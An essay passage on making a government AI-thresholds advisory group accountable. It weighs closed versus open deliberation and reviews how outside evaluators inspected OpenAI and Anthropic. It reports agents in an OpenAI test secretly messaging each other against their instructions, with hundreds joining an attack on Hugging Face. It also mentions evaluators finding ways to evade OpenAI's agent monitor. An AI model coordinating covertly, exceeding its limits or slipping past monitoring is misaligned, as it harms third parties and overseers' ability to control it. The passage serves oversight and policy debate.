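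The government should set the release date in advance, as the ministry would for its memos, or officials will release what suits them. Bruno reports that the FBI's director published files from the investigation of Hillary Clinton in 2016, citing intense public interest. Senator Elizabeth Warren then asked why the same standard didn't apply to the financial crisis, where a watchdog had referred nine people to the FBI and nobody had explained why the FBI recommended no prosecutions. Her objection was fair, and the director could have avoided it only by adopting a rule before either case.

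The Federal Reserve's transcripts suggest that publishing deliberations has a drawback, since members who expect their words to be read prepare more and ask fewer questions. For the thresholds group, a two-year delay before publication seems about right. By then the model that scored seven will be public or obsolete, and most members will still be in their jobs and able to answer for what they said.

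### Elster's closed committee and open plenary

Jon Elster advised constitution-makers to have committees draft in private and a full assembly debate the draft in public before deciding. He had compared the American convention with the French assembly of 1789, which debated in front of noisy galleries, and he thought that complete secrecy encourages bargaining between interests while complete publicity encourages grandstanding. Under his arrangement, committee members can try out ideas freely, but they have a reason to drop any they couldn't later defend in public.

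When a closed meeting drafts a text, a later open stage gives people a justification and a chance to object, provided the assembly can reject the text. In the American case, the closed convention in Philadelphia voted down a proposal for a bill of rights. George Mason, who had supported the proposal, refused to sign the constitution and circulated his objections. The states then held their own conventions, mostly in front of spectators, which could accept or reject the constitution but not change it. Massachusetts accepted it and recommended amendments. North Carolina did not accept it until Congress had proposed a bill of rights. Mason's published dissent and the states' power to refuse had together revived the proposal.

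The best criticism of Elster's sequence is that an open assembly can see a clause without seeing what was traded for it. In Philadelphia, delegates from the Deep South won a guarantee that Congress would not ban the import of slaves before 1808, and in exchange northern delegates won the power to regulate shipping by a simple majority. The two provisions look unrelated in the finished text. An assembly that changes one clause of such a bargain may undo the rest, so its members learn not to change the text. If party leaders have also told them how to vote, the debate the public sees can't affect anything.

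Under Elster's design, the group's draft thresholds would go to a parliamentary committee that takes evidence in public and can send the draft back. The members would probably ask why the group chose eight, but they might not think to ask what the best unreleased model had scored.

### Kogelmann's closed legislature

The philosopher Brian Kogelmann would close the part that Elster leaves open. In *Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021), he argues that legislators deliberate best behind closed doors, but only with a specific kind of accountability from outside the discussion and a specific way of selecting who takes part.

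His case for closed proceedings is largely Madison's argument that legislators change their minds and compromise more easily when voters can't watch. The two additions seem designed to replace what the public loses. Licon writes that an open legislature lets citizens check that someone is representing them and makes it harder for special interests to take over. Careful selection could protect representation, and outside accountability could guard against a takeover by special interests.

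A parliament might, for example, choose fifteen members by lot, with each party represented in proportion to its seats, and let them write a bill on AI thresholds in private. Three years later, an independent body would compare the law's effects with what the members had promised. In any version, an outside check on the finished law can be used to punish the group, but not to identify a member who argued for a company, because nobody outside heard her. This is a concern because, in David Stasavage's model of the union delegate, closed doors protect honest and disloyal representatives equally. Whoever controls the selection also gains much of the power that open debate used to restrain.

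Kogelmann's claim that closed deliberation is best is also partly empirical. The newest study of the Federal Reserve found that its members gave better recommendations when outsiders could see them. He may still be right about parliaments, because legislators have more to fear from voters than central bankers do.

### Inspectors at OpenAI

Another option is to let a few outsiders see everything and publish what they find. This should help most with accountability and catching mistakes, because an inspector can compare the official account with the files. AI companies have recently made serious attempts at this.

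In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents, models that operate a computer by themselves, could break into software. The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, and one from Redwood Research investigate. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August.

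The three spent six days at OpenAI. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. They also spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the visitors pointed out gaps, it invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set. They checked that set by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the set included the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity. Any inspector who depends on files a company hands over needs a similar test of whether they are complete.

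The visitors couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved, which the company had made inaccessible even to its own researchers. They had also agreed to answer only seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, and what they did and why. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the company's safeguards, its own investigation, and the similar message boards that agents had used in training since May. The public therefore learned a lot about what the agents did but very little about what the people in charge of them did.

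OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the visit. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, so the researchers paraphrased some of the others. But the researchers won the right to state whether anything important was missing, and they reported that nothing was, apart from the redactions they described.

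METR acknowledges two further weaknesses. Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to read them. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time. They also knew that a damaging report might discourage companies from inviting inspectors again, and this affected some of how they edited and redacted the report. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything, but any inspector who needs a company's permission to return will face the same pressure.

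### Evaluators who stay

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in his company with about the same access as employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

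In September, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 that Anthropic had first had the chance to edit. The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were considerably better. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stay off limits. Anthropic can't veto findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

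Anthropic also has two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest still need its approval to publish. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is only partly right, because bank examiners are backed by a regulator that can order the bank to change, and METR has no such power. METR can, however, tell the public what it thinks, while bank examiners mostly keep their findings confidential.

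These terms soon had a hard test when METR studied, from August to late October, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A company whose models build better models might acquire dangerous abilities very suddenly. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and saw no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that had mattered most to the conclusions, saying that the evidence could help other developers. METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, and warned that readers must rely on its judgement far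 more than is ideal.

The main limit of inspection as a safeguard is that it can show people that a claim has survived a check but doesn't give them the reasons for the claim, so it does little for justification. It can still be very useful. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but they thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders would have struggled to learn that from the company's own account.

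OpenAI has moved more slowly. METR and Redwood spent three weeks in the summer attacking the system it uses to monitor its agents, and found several ways to evade it. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. This time the evaluators couldn't even disclose on their own authority that OpenAI had redacted something.

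On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo researchers are to spend four months at the company looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. OpenAI may withhold confidential evidence from publication, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. It also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it in writing or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

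Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are brief, the evaluators get far less access than employees have, and none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so later phases may go further.

Even with generous access, outside evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them said they were dismissed over their contacts with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, a colleague who read about the dismissals might hesitate to answer an evaluator's question.

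The companies also choose their inspectors and sometimes pay them. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of tie in an open letter. METR took no fee for its work on the Hugging Face attack, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

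### The group of twelve, with and without safeguards

The thresholds group could combine several of these measures. Under a full set, it would publish its reasons, the options it rejected, signed dissents, and a list of members with their employers and funders. Parliament would choose two inspectors to attend from the first meeting, see the companies' scores and publish their findings. A parliamentary committee would take comments on the draft for three months and could refuse it. The transcript would become public after two years, except for the details of any break-in still used as a test.

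| | No safeguard | Published reasons only | Full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is eight a sensible threshold? | Outsiders see a number | They can test the argument for eight | They can compare it with the cases for five and twelve |
| Did anyone want a stricter one? | They can't tell | Only if the group mentions it | Yes, and they know who |
| Who stood to gain? | They can't tell | They can't tell | They know the members' employers and funders |
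| Did the score of seven affect the choice? | They can't tell | They can't tell | The inspectors report on it; the transcript shows who raised it |
| Can critics change the result? | Only after adoption | Only after adoption, with better arguments | Before adoption, for three months |
| Cost in candour | None from outsiders | Small: members favour reasons that read well | Larger: more prepared remarks, and company staff may volunteer less |
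| Cost in hazard | The threshold itself tells developers what to stay under | Slightly more, if the reasons reveal how the test works | Two more people who could leak, and a transcript that someone may edit badly |

Published reasons leave three of the first four questions largely unanswered, including the one about the companies' scores. The group could argue honestly and persuasively for eight, and nobody outside would know that the number also suited every company.

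The inspectors add little risk of a leak. If each person who knows the secrets has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them, going from twelve people to fourteen raises the chance of a leak from 11 per cent to 13. The inspectors' effect on candour is harder to estimate. The companies gave their scores voluntarily, and an engineer who expects to see her words in a transcript may advise her employer to withhold its next score. The group could let the companies give their scores to the inspectors alone, who would tell the other members only whether a proposed threshold fell suspiciously close to a company's score. That would protect the information, but the members would have to set a threshold without knowing what current models can do.

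If the companies refused to take part on these terms, the transcript is probably the safeguard to give up first, because the dissents already show who disagreed and the inspectors can report on the scores while the draft can still be changed. Dropping the parliamentary committee would do more harm, because no other safeguard here lets the public stop a bad threshold before it takes effect. If the transcript is kept, it should be released before the government plans to revise the thresholds. If the revision came after eighteen months and the transcript after two years, the people revising the thresholds would lack the best account of how the original thresholds were chosen.
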